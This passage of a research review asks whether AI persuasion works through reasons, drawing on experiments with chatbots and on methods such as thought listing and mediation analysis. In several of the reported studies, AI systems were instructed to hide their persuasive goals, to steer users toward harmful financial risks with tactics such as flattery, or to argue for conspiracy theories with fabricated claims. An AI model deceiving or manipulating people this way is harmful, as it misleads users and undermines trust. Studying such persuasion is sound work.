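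In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading AI responses that varied in confidence and detail. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in ratings. Highly confident responses also shifted ratings, but made fewer people switch sides. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when the response sounded unsure, often because they had misunderstood which side it supported. A hesitant tone can therefore make a message less persuasive by making it less clear. Researchers should ask participants which position the response supported before attributing a difference in persuasion to trust or manipulation.

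The effect of a synthetic voice would be easier to isolate, since a computer can read the same script in a calm voice and an urgent one. Video research gives some idea of what to expect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

### Conversation, speed and length

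Changing some features of delivery also changes the content. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a static message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in that time an AI can introduce new facts and answer the listener's objections. To separate the effect of conversing from the effect of the content, researchers could let one person talk to the AI and show the transcript to another person with similar views. Even then, the second person might have needed answers to different questions.

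The same problem affects the largest comparison between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, who were not told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, listeners rated a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The AI moved them 8.2 points more than randomly recruited laypeople, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

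These results don't isolate delivery, because the persuaders chose their own arguments. One condition came closer by limiting some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily until its average was close to the debaters'. They also let the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place. The table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

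| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write briefly and slowly. The difference in persuasiveness was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

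Short messages leave less room for facts, so the restriction also reduced *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. The results therefore don't show that speed or length persuaded people regardless of content. Given that conversations lasted about six and a half turns, the restricted AI made roughly one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unrestricted AI, but its listeners still heard only a third as many claims.

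Listeners' ratings also suggest that the missing information mattered. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, though, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this.

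Even if the number of claims was responsible, it could have worked in several ways. Each claim might have added some support, or a longer list might have been more likely to include the one argument a listener found convincing. Listeners might also have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the claims, in which case information density would itself be a cue. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total did, which is hard to explain if listeners were good at checking what they heard.

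Speed could also have its own effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give listeners less opportunity to think of counterarguments, which would count as bypassing on the opportunity reading. Researchers could test this by giving three AIs the same 12 claims and comparing how much each one persuades. One would send the claims immediately, another would wait 92 seconds, and the third would spread them over longer messages. Since the claims are the same, the differences in persuasion between the AIs would measure the effect of delivery.

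### When a cue is a good reason

If a careful experiment finds that people are persuaded more when an AI sounds confident, they may still be reasoning well, because confidence is often evidence. Suppose a chatbot writes "this is well established" about 60% of its true claims and 20% of its false ones. A true claim is then three times as likely as a false one to carry the phrase, so a listener who was 50% sure of a claim should become 75% sure when she sees it. Some philosophers and psychologists defend shortcuts like this as a normal part of good reasoning.

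In the experiment, a computer adds the phrase at random, so it is equally likely to appear with true and false claims (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the listener doesn't know this and relies on what the phrase usually indicates, she has been misinformed about how the message was written, much as someone who reads about an invented trial has been misinformed about the evidence. A delivery effect shows bypassing only if the cue is uninformative in that setting and the listener has good reason to know it.

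Researchers can meet this condition by telling participants that a coin toss decided how confident the AI would sound. They can also begin with practice questions and reveal the answers, so that participants learn the confident replies are right no more often than the hesitant ones. If a confident tone still persuades participants more, their reaction is much harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence. A simpler check is to ask a separate group how often they would expect a confident AI to be right, which shows how large an effect people's assumptions would justify.

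This matters for interpreting some published results. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph is some evidence that an event took place and a generated image isn't, so people who believed the claims less after seeing the label were responding to a reason. The title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* states a similar finding. Listeners who think a model is biased have grounds to suspect it has left out facts favouring the other side.

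Source labels can be evidence too. Ballot and colleagues found that people thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI, and suggest that people discussing something important to them also use the source to help them judge accurately. Emojis seem more clearly irrelevant, since they give no information about flood barriers. But Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them, which would be a reason for caution.

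### Does the effect survive disclosure?

Another approach is to use the same AI with everyone but tell some listeners how it is trying to influence them. If an influence works only while it is hidden, disclosure should remove it. Good evidence should still persuade a listener who knows that someone chose it to persuade her.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in a study of 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot had instructions to argue for a policy with facts and evidence, and to hide its persuasive goal. A third group saw the AI label and also read these instructions, including the position the chatbot would defend. The chatbot's effect on this group was 6.3 points, about half the 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label. People who had read the instructions also reported more counterarguing.

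*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an interface disclosed an AI's particular tactics during the conversation. The 488 participants asked for advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. After the AI's third reply, the interface warned half of them that the AI could be manipulative. It then marked replies that used tactics such as flattery, and participants could open a marked reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the AI's hidden goal. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

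A smaller effect after disclosure doesn't prove that the influence bypassed reason, because disclosure gives people new evidence. Someone who learns that a chatbot has been told to conceal its purpose should worry about what else it is concealing, and someone who learns that an AI financial adviser is meant to get her to take risks should trust its advice less. Careful listeners would therefore have been persuaded less in both experiments, even if they had been weighing the evidence all along. An influence that survives disclosure may still bypass reason, since a daughter can recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

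Both experiments disclosed both a technique and a motive, so neither shows which one mattered. In *Just the facts*, telling people only that the AI aimed to change their minds did not prevent it from doing so. To isolate the technique, researchers could tell one group "this chatbot will compliment you" and tell another group only the chatbot's goal.

Researchers would also have to check that the disclosure didn't change the AI's messages. Smith and colleagues instructed their AI to back off when participants resisted, so people who argued back after a warning may have faced less pressure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld from the chatbot's server which disclosure each person had seen, but people who had read the instructions still wrote slightly more messages. Any chatbot that adapts to its listener may change its messages in response to a disclosure's effects on that listener.

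Naming a tactic accurately is also difficult. Smith and colleagues could do it because they made the AI choose its tactic before writing each reply and passed that choice to the interface. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

The most informative experiment would vary both disclosure and the strength of the arguments. Suppose an AI moves people 12 points with strong arguments and 8 with weak ones. If disclosing the technique changes these figures to 11 and 2, it has made people more sensitive to the quality of the reasons, which suggests that the undisclosed technique had been interfering with their judgement. If it changes them to 6 and 2, the gap is still 4 points, and people have only become more suspicious of everything the AI tells them.

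## Can people's thoughts, memories and explanations show how an AI persuaded them?

Experiments that compare groups of listeners show what changed their beliefs, but the researchers don't observe anyone weighing a reason. Psychologists have tried to get more direct evidence of that weighing by having people write down their thoughts, testing what they remember, and asking them why they changed their minds.

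### Listing thoughts

In *thought listing*, people write down whatever went through their minds while they read or heard a message. Coders then mark whether each thought is favourable or unfavourable to the message's conclusion, and whether it is about the message's content or something else. The woman who asked a chatbot about the shingles vaccine might write these four thoughts.

| Thought | Direction | Subject |
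|---|---|---|
| "Nine in ten is better than I expected." | Favourable | Content |
| "Dad takes steroids, so would the trial have left him out?" | Unfavourable | Content |
| "It really seems to care about him." | Favourable | The chatbot's manner |
| "Why is it so keen on this?" | Unfavourable | The chatbot's motives |

Researchers would have some reason to suspect bypassing if nearly all of a chatbot's listeners wrote only about its manner. If the listeners' thoughts about the content turned unfavourable when the arguments got worse, they had evidently noticed how good the arguments were.

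The method grew out of a theory in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) that people are persuaded less by a message than by their own reactions to it. In experiments at Ohio State University, students read 12 arguments for making degrees more career-focused and then listed their thoughts. They could have copied the arguments, but most of the thoughts they listed were their own. In one experiment with 48 students, the balance of original thoughts for and against career-focused degrees correlated at 0.39 with the students' final opinions, after adjusting for their initial opinions. For thoughts taken from the message, the correlation was 0.06. However, Greenwald notes that nearly all the borrowed thoughts favoured career-focused degrees, so there was little variation to correlate with opinions.

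Thoughts can also result from an opinion instead of causing it. Among the same 48 students, opinions before reading correlated at 0.71 with the overall balance of the thoughts they listed afterwards. A daughter who already likes vaccines will probably write favourable things about any argument for a vaccine.

Even when a person's thoughts change her mind, they may be poor evidence that she judged the question well. Greenwald and Rosita Albert randomly assigned about 180 students to argue for either a general or a specialised education. Each student made up five arguments for the assigned side and studied another student's arguments for the opposite side. Every set of arguments was made up by one student and studied by another, so the made-up and studied arguments were equally good on average. The students' opinions still ended up closer to the side they had argued for.

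A chatbot could use this effect by asking the daughter to explain why the vaccine might help her father. She would then list favourable thoughts about the content. These thoughts would be her own, but she would list them only because the chatbot had prompted her to look for reasons on one side.

### Remembering the arguments

How well people remember arguments is a poor predictor of whether those arguments persuaded them. Asking people to recall an AI's arguments is therefore a weak test of how it persuaded them, even though a student who remembers nothing from a lecture has probably learned nothing.

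Robert Love, one of Greenwald's students, had 68 people read a message containing three arguments, either for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the US Secretary of State. They wrote a one-sentence reaction to each argument. Love tested their opinions and their memory immediately and a week later. Their opinions had an average correlation of 0.03 with the number of arguments they remembered and 0.52 with how favorable their reactions were on balance.

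The comparison is somewhat unfair. The memory score counted every argument a person remembered, including those they rejected, while the reaction score subtracted unfavourable reactions from favourable ones. Love also measured final opinions by having people list their thoughts, so the 0.52 partly reflects the similarity between two lists written by the same person.

Another of Greenwald's experiments gives better evidence because it manipulated memory directly. Fifty-five students read the same 12 arguments about foreign aid, six for it and six against. One group then rehearsed the arguments for it, another those against, and a third all 12. The students who rehearsed one side remembered an average of 3.0 of that side's six arguments and 0.3 of the other side's six. Yet the three groups' opinions did not differ detectably, immediately or a week later. With about 18 students in each group,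 the experiment could have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, but a large effect of memory is unlikely.

Other students had read only one side's six arguments, and their opinions did differ depending on which side they had read. The arguments students had read seem to have affected their opinions more than the ones they could remember. People can adjust their opinion as they read and then forget the details, much as they can remember that a restaurant was good after forgetting what they ate.

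People can also remember an argument because they found it ridiculous. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* compares a careless listener to an unprepared student who guesses "b" in a multiple-choice exam because "c" has come up twice. This student may understand and remember every question without having thought about the subject. Whether people remember an AI's arguments is therefore little evidence of whether they reasoned about them or the AI bypassed their reasoning. A memory test is more useful as a basic check on attention, since someone who can't say which side the AI took has probably not weighed its case.

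### Asking people what persuaded them

Researchers could ask people why they changed their minds. In *Just the facts*, people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's use of evidence. The best-known reason to doubt such answers comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977).

In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

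In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version rated his accent and mannerisms as more appealing. They denied that liking him had affected these ratings, and some who saw the cold version thought his accent had made them dislike him. Someone could similarly believe she likes a chatbot because its arguments are good, when its warmth has made the arguments seem good.

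Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often explain their judgements using common-sense theories about what usually influences people. In several studies, outsiders who only read about the situation named the same influences as the participants did. Most people think that evidence ought to persuade them, so they might say that an AI's evidence persuaded them whether or not it did.

Critics replied that some of these tests were unfair. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that each participant usually sees only one version of an experiment. The students who saw the warm teacher could not know how they would have rated his accent if he had been cold, whereas the researchers could compare the two groups. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose their stockings. If they examined the pairs from left to right and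 preferred each new pair when it seemed no worse than the last, they would often have chosen the one on the right without using its position as a reason.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly well what they are thinking while they do a task, but often have to guess when explaining why they did something. This favours asking people to list their thoughts rather than say what persuaded them, and asking during the conversation rather than afterwards. But listing thoughts during a conversation may make people think harder than usual, so an experiment also needs a group that doesn't list its thoughts.

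Researchers could also test participants' explanations by showing outsiders a description of the conversation, without any results, and asking what would persuade people. If the outsiders also say "the evidence", participants who gave that answer may be repeating a common assumption. A more demanding test would randomly vary the chatbot's warmth. If the warm version persuaded participants who said warmth didn't affect them as much as it persuaded everyone else, their explanations are not reliable.

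### What people told DebunkBot

Transcripts contain some of people's unprompted reactions. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of transcripts from the original debunking experiment. They focused on participants who had resisted its chatbot, DebunkBot. One told the chatbot that it "can't distinguish nuance" and believed whatever it read. Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

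Wardle and colleagues call this *negative anthropomorphism*, or attributing unflattering human qualities, such as gullibility, to a machine. They argue that if experiments ignore how people see the AI, researchers may credit its arguments with effects that really depend on those perceptions. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot has access to all human knowledge might defer to it, while someone who thinks its developers are politically biased might dismiss the same facts.

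Wardle and colleagues also question what the experiment tested. They say that randomised experiments cannot control the intervention itself, because every conversation took its own course. The chatbot produced about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. Without being told to, it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, such as asking open questions, affirming what the person said and summarising it back to them.

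This doesn't invalidate the estimate of DebunkBot's average effect, because people were randomly assigned to talk to it. But it is a good reason not to assume that the facts alone produced the effect, although the results of *Just the facts* have since reduced the worry that something else contributed.

The transcripts are limited evidence too, because people who resist persuasion can also misjudge the causes of their opinions. A person who says that he can't argue with a computer may have rejected the facts for some other reason. Wardle and colleagues also quote a remark about distrusting official government sources. They count it as a reaction to the chatbot's naivety, but it is also an ordinary objection to the evidence. Coders would need clear rules for such cases before they could count how often people responded to the content. Still, if people's view of the AI affects both what they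 think during a conversation and how far they change their minds, the usual statistical analysis of how persuasion works has serious problems.

### Mediation analysis

In a mediation analysis, the *mediator* is the intermediate step that an effect may pass through, such as GPT-4's tactics in *Just the facts*. In a hypothetical experiment, one group talks to a chatbot that gives evidence for the shingles vaccine, and another talks to one that argues for it without evidence. The mediator is the number of favourable thoughts each person lists about what the chatbot said.

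People who receive evidence move 12 points on average, and people who don't move 2, so the *total effect* of the evidence is 10 points. The evidence also raises the average number of favourable thoughts from 1 to 3. Among people who talked to the same chatbot, each additional favourable thought goes with 4 more points of movement. The analysis then gives

indirect effect = 2 extra thoughts × 4 points per thought = 8 points,

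direct effect = 10 − 8 = 2 points.

The *indirect effect* is the part of the persuasion that supposedly happens through favourable thoughts, and the *direct effect* is the rest. From these figures, a researcher might conclude that 80% of the persuasion came from people thinking about the evidence.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose half the people in each group trust AI and half don't, but nobody asked them. If trust affects both the mediator and the outcome, the same averages could arise.

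| Chatbot | Trust in AI | Favourable thoughts | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Low | 0 | −2 |
| No evidence | High | 2 | +6 |
| Evidence | Low | 2 | +8 |
| Evidence | High | 4 | +16 |

In each group, trusting people list 2 more favourable thoughts and move 8 points further. This could mean that each thought adds 4 points, but researchers would see the same numbers if the thoughts had no effect, trust added 8 points, and the evidence added 10 points by some other route. The indirect effect would then be zero rather than 8 points.

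Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It puts about equal numbers of trusting people in each group, so the total effect of 10 points is sound. But the computer didn't assign how many favourable thoughts each person had, only which chatbot they talked to, so people with four thoughts may differ from people with two in many other ways. The mediation result in *Just the facts* has the same weakness.

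If researchers measure trust, they can compare people who trust AI equally. For factors they haven't measured, they can use *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, the error in the estimated effect of each thought is

extra movement among trusting people × rise in the share of trusting people per thought.

In the table, trusting people move 8 points more than others, and their share rises by 0.5 per thought, from 0% to 100% over two thoughts. The error is therefore 8 × 0.5 = 4 points, the whole estimated effect of each thought. If trusting people moved only 4 points more and their share rose by 0.2 per thought, the error would be 0.8 points. The effect of each thought would then fall from 4 points to 3.2, and the indirect effect from 8 points to 6.4. Sensitivity analysis can't show whether such a factor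 exists, but researchers can compare how strong it would have to be to account for the estimate with the strength of factors they have measured.

A better solution is to randomise the mediator. Greenwald's foreign-aid experiment did this for memory by assigning the arguments that students rehearsed. Thoughts are harder to assign, because telling the daughter to think of objections might also suggest that good objections exist, which could change her belief before she had thought of any. An AI's behaviour is easier to control, because researchers can fix how many facts it gives.

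### The Levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. For each conversation, a computer randomly chose one of eight instructions for the AI. The results below come from the July preprint; the journal version appeared in *Science* later that year.

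| Strategy | Instruction to the AI |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the person's own moral values |
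| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from British parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely among all these strategies |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt worked best. It moved people 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (its information density). On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with professional fact-checkers' counts. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more (correlation 0.76). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the information prompt's advantage over the basic one corresponds to seven or eight more claims.

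The interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data fit almost any positive relationship. One reason is that the researchers compared only eight points, the average results for each prompt, rather than individual listeners. The slope is more precise because it describes how steeply persuasion rises with the number of claims, while the correlation describes how closely the prompts follow a straight line.

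Comparing prompts rather than individuals was sensible because the prompts were assigned at random. In a comparison of individuals, scepticism could affect the result, because sceptical people can draw out more claims by asking for facts. But a prompt also changes things other than the number of claims. An AI that follows the deep canvassing prompt spends part of the conversation asking questions, which leaves it less time to argue. An AI with the information prompt might write longer or more confident messages. If one of these differences changed people's minds, the effect would wrongly appear to come from the number of claims.

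### Evidence or volume?

On one interpretation, people weighed each claim as a further reason. On the other, they took the number of claims as a cue that the side making them must be right. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists the number of arguments among its examples of cues that persuade people who aren't examining the arguments. On either interpretation, persuasion would rise with the number of claims.

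The AI's claims were less accurate when it was more persuasive, which might seem to favour the second interpretation. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A statistical model was also used to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive. In those conversations, the AI moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

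But these AIs also made more *accurate* claims. The most persuasive conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6, with fewer than 5 accurate and about 1 inaccurate. Listeners who could perfectly tell true claims from false ones might therefore still have found the first group more persuasive.

In one part of the study, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of false information by instructing a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to make things up. This did not make it detectably more persuasive than it was with the ordinary information prompt. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that lied much more often. Across all the conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims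 added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They suggest that the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

The study therefore supports the conclusion that filling a conversation with apparent evidence is an effective way for an AI to persuade people about politics, and seems to work better than stories or appeals to moral values. But the study doesn't establish that people examined the evidence.

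An experiment could separate the two interpretations by varying the number and quality of the claims independently. Petty and Cacioppo did something similar in 1984 by giving students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a comprehensive exam. Students whom the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, regardless of quality. For students who might have to take it, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, and adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

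With an AI, researchers could write the claims in advance, have independent judges grade how well each supports the conclusion, and randomly assign people to one of four versions. The table gives invented results, in points of belief change, for listeners who weigh each claim and for listeners who respond only to volume.

| What the AI presents | Listeners weigh the claims | Listeners respond to volume |
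|---|---|---|
| 4 strong claims | 6 | 6 |
| The same 4 claims, each stated in three ways | 6 | 10 |
| 4 strong claims and 8 weak ones | 7 | 10 |
| 12 strong claims | 12 | 10 |

The last three versions all contain 12 statements and could be equally long, so comparing them avoids the effect of length. Real results would probably lie between the two columns. If repeating the 4 claims moved people 8 points and 12 different strong claims moved them 12, then 2 of the 6 points gained by adding statements would come from repetition alone. Some of those 2 points might come from people who understood a claim only when they read it a second time. Researchers could check this by asking a few questions about what the claims meant.

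Some listeners might also have a good reason to be impressed by a long list, since a human expert who can immediately give 12 facts for a position may be more likely to be right than one who can think of only four. But if a chatbot can produce 12 facts for either side of any issue, the length of its list isn't evidence for either side. As with a confident tone, researchers would have to make this clear to participants, for instance by first showing them the chatbot arguing both sides of an unrelated question at equal length.

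## Does a belief that lasts show that it was formed through reasons?

People who still hold a belief two months after a chatbot persuaded them of it may not have thought it through, though one might expect the effect of flattery to have faded by then. Psychologists have long studied both the *persistence* of a new belief, which is how long it lasts when nobody challenges it, and its *resistance*, which is how well it survives a challenge.

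### Why careful thought should make a belief last

Petty and Cacioppo began work on the elaboration likelihood model partly to explain why some attitude changes last much longer than others. On their account, someone who thinks carefully about a message connects it with what she already knows. A daughter who works out what the shingles trial means for her father has linked her view of the vaccine to his age, his prescriptions and her earlier beliefs about side effects. If she forgets one of these links, or someone disproves it, the others still support her view. A daughter who relied on the chatbot's confident tone has much less to support hers. An experiment by Chaiken (1980) supports this account, since opinion changes based on a message's content lasted longer than those based on its source.

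*The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes* (Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues, 2013) summarises a classic test that Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty published in 1992. People with a high or low need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking, saw an advertisement for a new product. It persuaded both groups equally at first, but over the next two days the effect faded less in the high group. The equal start matters because a group that began with a more favourable view might have stayed ahead even if both groups' views had faded at the same rate.

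Cárdaba and colleagues used a similar design with 76 students in Madrid. Some students read seven strong arguments for the benefits of South American immigration, and the others read about introducing swipe cards at the university. The immigration message also contained simple cues, such as an encouraging title and references to prestigious sources. Immediately afterwards, the students who read it rated South American immigrants at 6.07 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.03 among the others, and need for cognition made no detectable difference to the effect. Two days later, after adjusting for the first ratings, the researchers could still detect the message's effect among students with a high need for cognition but not among those with a low one.

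Neither experiment randomly assigned how much people thought. Those who enjoy thinking may have kept thinking about the message over the two days, or remembered their first rating better and repeated it. Two days is also a short time. *Persuasive communication of risk information* reports a field study of 178 people's views on the risks of large-scale coal use. As the model predicts, credible sources were more persuasive only among people who were less likely to think carefully. But 14 months later, almost none of the change in views remained overall.

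### How long an AI's influence lasts

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports the best-known evidence about AI, from experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds arguing against the theory with the treatment group, and talked with the control group about subjects such as firefighters or the American medical system. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%.

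In the first of the two main experiments, the researchers asked the 774 participants to rate their theory again after 10 days and after two months. Neither follow-up showed a detectable change since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31, so any average rebound was probably small. The conversation had also lowered participants' average belief in a set of 15 common conspiracy theories by 3.05 points, and 2.46 points of that drop remained at two months.

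The researchers took this durability as a sign that participants had seriously considered the arguments, because the central route to persuasion is known to produce lasting change. Later experiments by Boissin, Rabb and their colleagues found the same immediate drop in belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also reports this drop in the four experiments described earlier, in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. However, participants in these later experiments gave their last ratings before leaving the study, so the replications don't show whether the effect lasts.

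An AI's influence on political opinions has faded more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month after its first experiment.

Facts and evidence were central to the debunking conversations and were also the most effective strategy in the Levers study, yet the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted and the change in political views faded. This suggests that persistence is a poor measure of how much people relied on reasons. Other differences could explain the gap. Someone who has learned why a photograph of the moon landing looks odd may hear nothing more about it for months, while someone persuaded about a British policy will hear politicians and friends argue against it. Support for a policy also depends on values, which a nine-minute conversation may leave unchanged.

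A comparison within one experiment would be more informative. The Levers study randomly assigned the AI's strategies, so researchers could use the same design to test whether opinions changed by evidence last longer than opinions changed by storytelling. They would need to compare the share of each effect that remains, because a strategy with a larger initial effect could have more left after a month even if it faded at the same rate.

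### Correcting a false belief within minutes

Costello and colleagues also tested whether people would give up a belief that an AI had just encouraged. After the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim.

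In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

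The correction may not have removed all of the first AI's influence. Participants whose AI argued against the theory from the start ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. Since people were randomly assigned to the two AIs, those who were misled and then corrected still believed their theories about 6 and 10 points more strongly than they otherwise might have. But the correcting AI was asked only to rebut particular false claims, not to make the most persuasive case against the theory, which could explain some or all of the difference.

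In the fourth experiment, both groups received the correction. It reversed the effect of arguing for the theories and preserved the effect of arguing against them. The correcting AI probably treated the theories as false in both groups, so participants could have produced this pattern either by weighing the corrections on their merits or by simply agreeing with the last speaker.

These results provide little evidence about beliefs that people have held for weeks, because the beliefs in the experiments were only minutes old. After a month, someone may have repeated the theory to friends, looked for more support and begun to act on it. She may also have forgotten the AI's claims but kept its conclusion, so rebutting those claims would have less effect. Outside an experiment, the person correcting her will rarely have a transcript of what the AI told her, or the instructions that told it to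 deceive her.

The correction also came from an AI, which matters because participants who trusted AI moved further in whichever direction it argued. Someone persuaded by one chatbot may therefore be unusually easy for another to persuade, and her reaction to the second doesn't show whether she would listen to her doctor. Participants also had a reason to lower their ratings before the second conversation began, because they had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims. Researchers could separate these influences by giving some people only the notice and having either an AI or a human deliver the same rebuttal to the others.

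Deliberately leaving people with false beliefs for a month would be hard to justify, and Costello and colleagues made sure to correct everyone they had tried to mislead before ending the study. An experiment that measures beliefs after a delay could instead use a harmless fictional question, such as whether an invented city should build a flood barrier, or a real question with respectable evidence on both sides.

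### Why neither persistence nor resistance is enough

Many beliefs last for years without good reasons to support them. Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite research showing that the political attitudes of civil rights workers changed little over 20 years, but also point out that racist opinions are notoriously hard to change. Habit and loyalty can also preserve a belief. A man who has supported one party since childhood may keep believing its claims because giving them up would feel like betraying his family.

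Careful thinking can even make a poor judgement harder to change. Cárdaba and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Duane Wegener, Jason Clark and Richard Petty, in which people used group stereotypes to judge individuals. Those who thought more about the individuals made judgements as extreme as those who thought less, but theirs were harder to change, which reflected the amount of thought rather than its quality.

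The order in which people hear two sides can have a similar effect. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* describes a mock-jury study in which the prosecution and defence interpreted the same ambiguous confession in opposite ways. Participants with a high need for cognition tended to base their verdicts on the interpretation they heard first, while those with a low need relied more on the later one. An AI that reached thoughtful listeners before its opponents could therefore gain a lasting advantage even if its arguments were no better.

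But a belief formed through good reasoning should sometimes disappear quickly. If the daughter learns a week later that the researchers have withdrawn the vaccine trial because of errors, she ought to lose much of her confidence. A test that rewarded only persistence or resistance would count this against her. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 355 and 725 participants, on how people respond to corrections of misinformation in the news. Changes of attitude after a correction were related to fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but not to need for cognition. Accepting a good correction may therefore depend more on being able to reason well than on enjoying reasoning.

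### Strong and weak counterarguments after a delay

A better test would challenge the belief after a delay and vary the quality of the challenge. Researchers would let a chatbot persuade people, wait a month, and then randomly assign those who return to read a strong counterargument, a weak one or nothing new. For the daughter, the strong counterargument might be a large trial in which the vaccine did little for people taking steroids, as her father does. The weak one might be that a neighbour felt ill the day after his injection. The measure is then

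counterargument gap = drop after the strong counterargument − drop after the weak one.

A belief that someone holds for reasons should weaken more in response to the strong counterargument. The table shows four invented results, in points on a 100-point scale, after subtracting any change in the group that read nothing new.

| Drop after strong counterargument | Drop after weak counterargument | What it would suggest |
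|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | The belief responds to the quality of the evidence against it |
| 2 | 1 | Identity, habit or distrust of critics may be protecting the belief, or people may have other good evidence for it |
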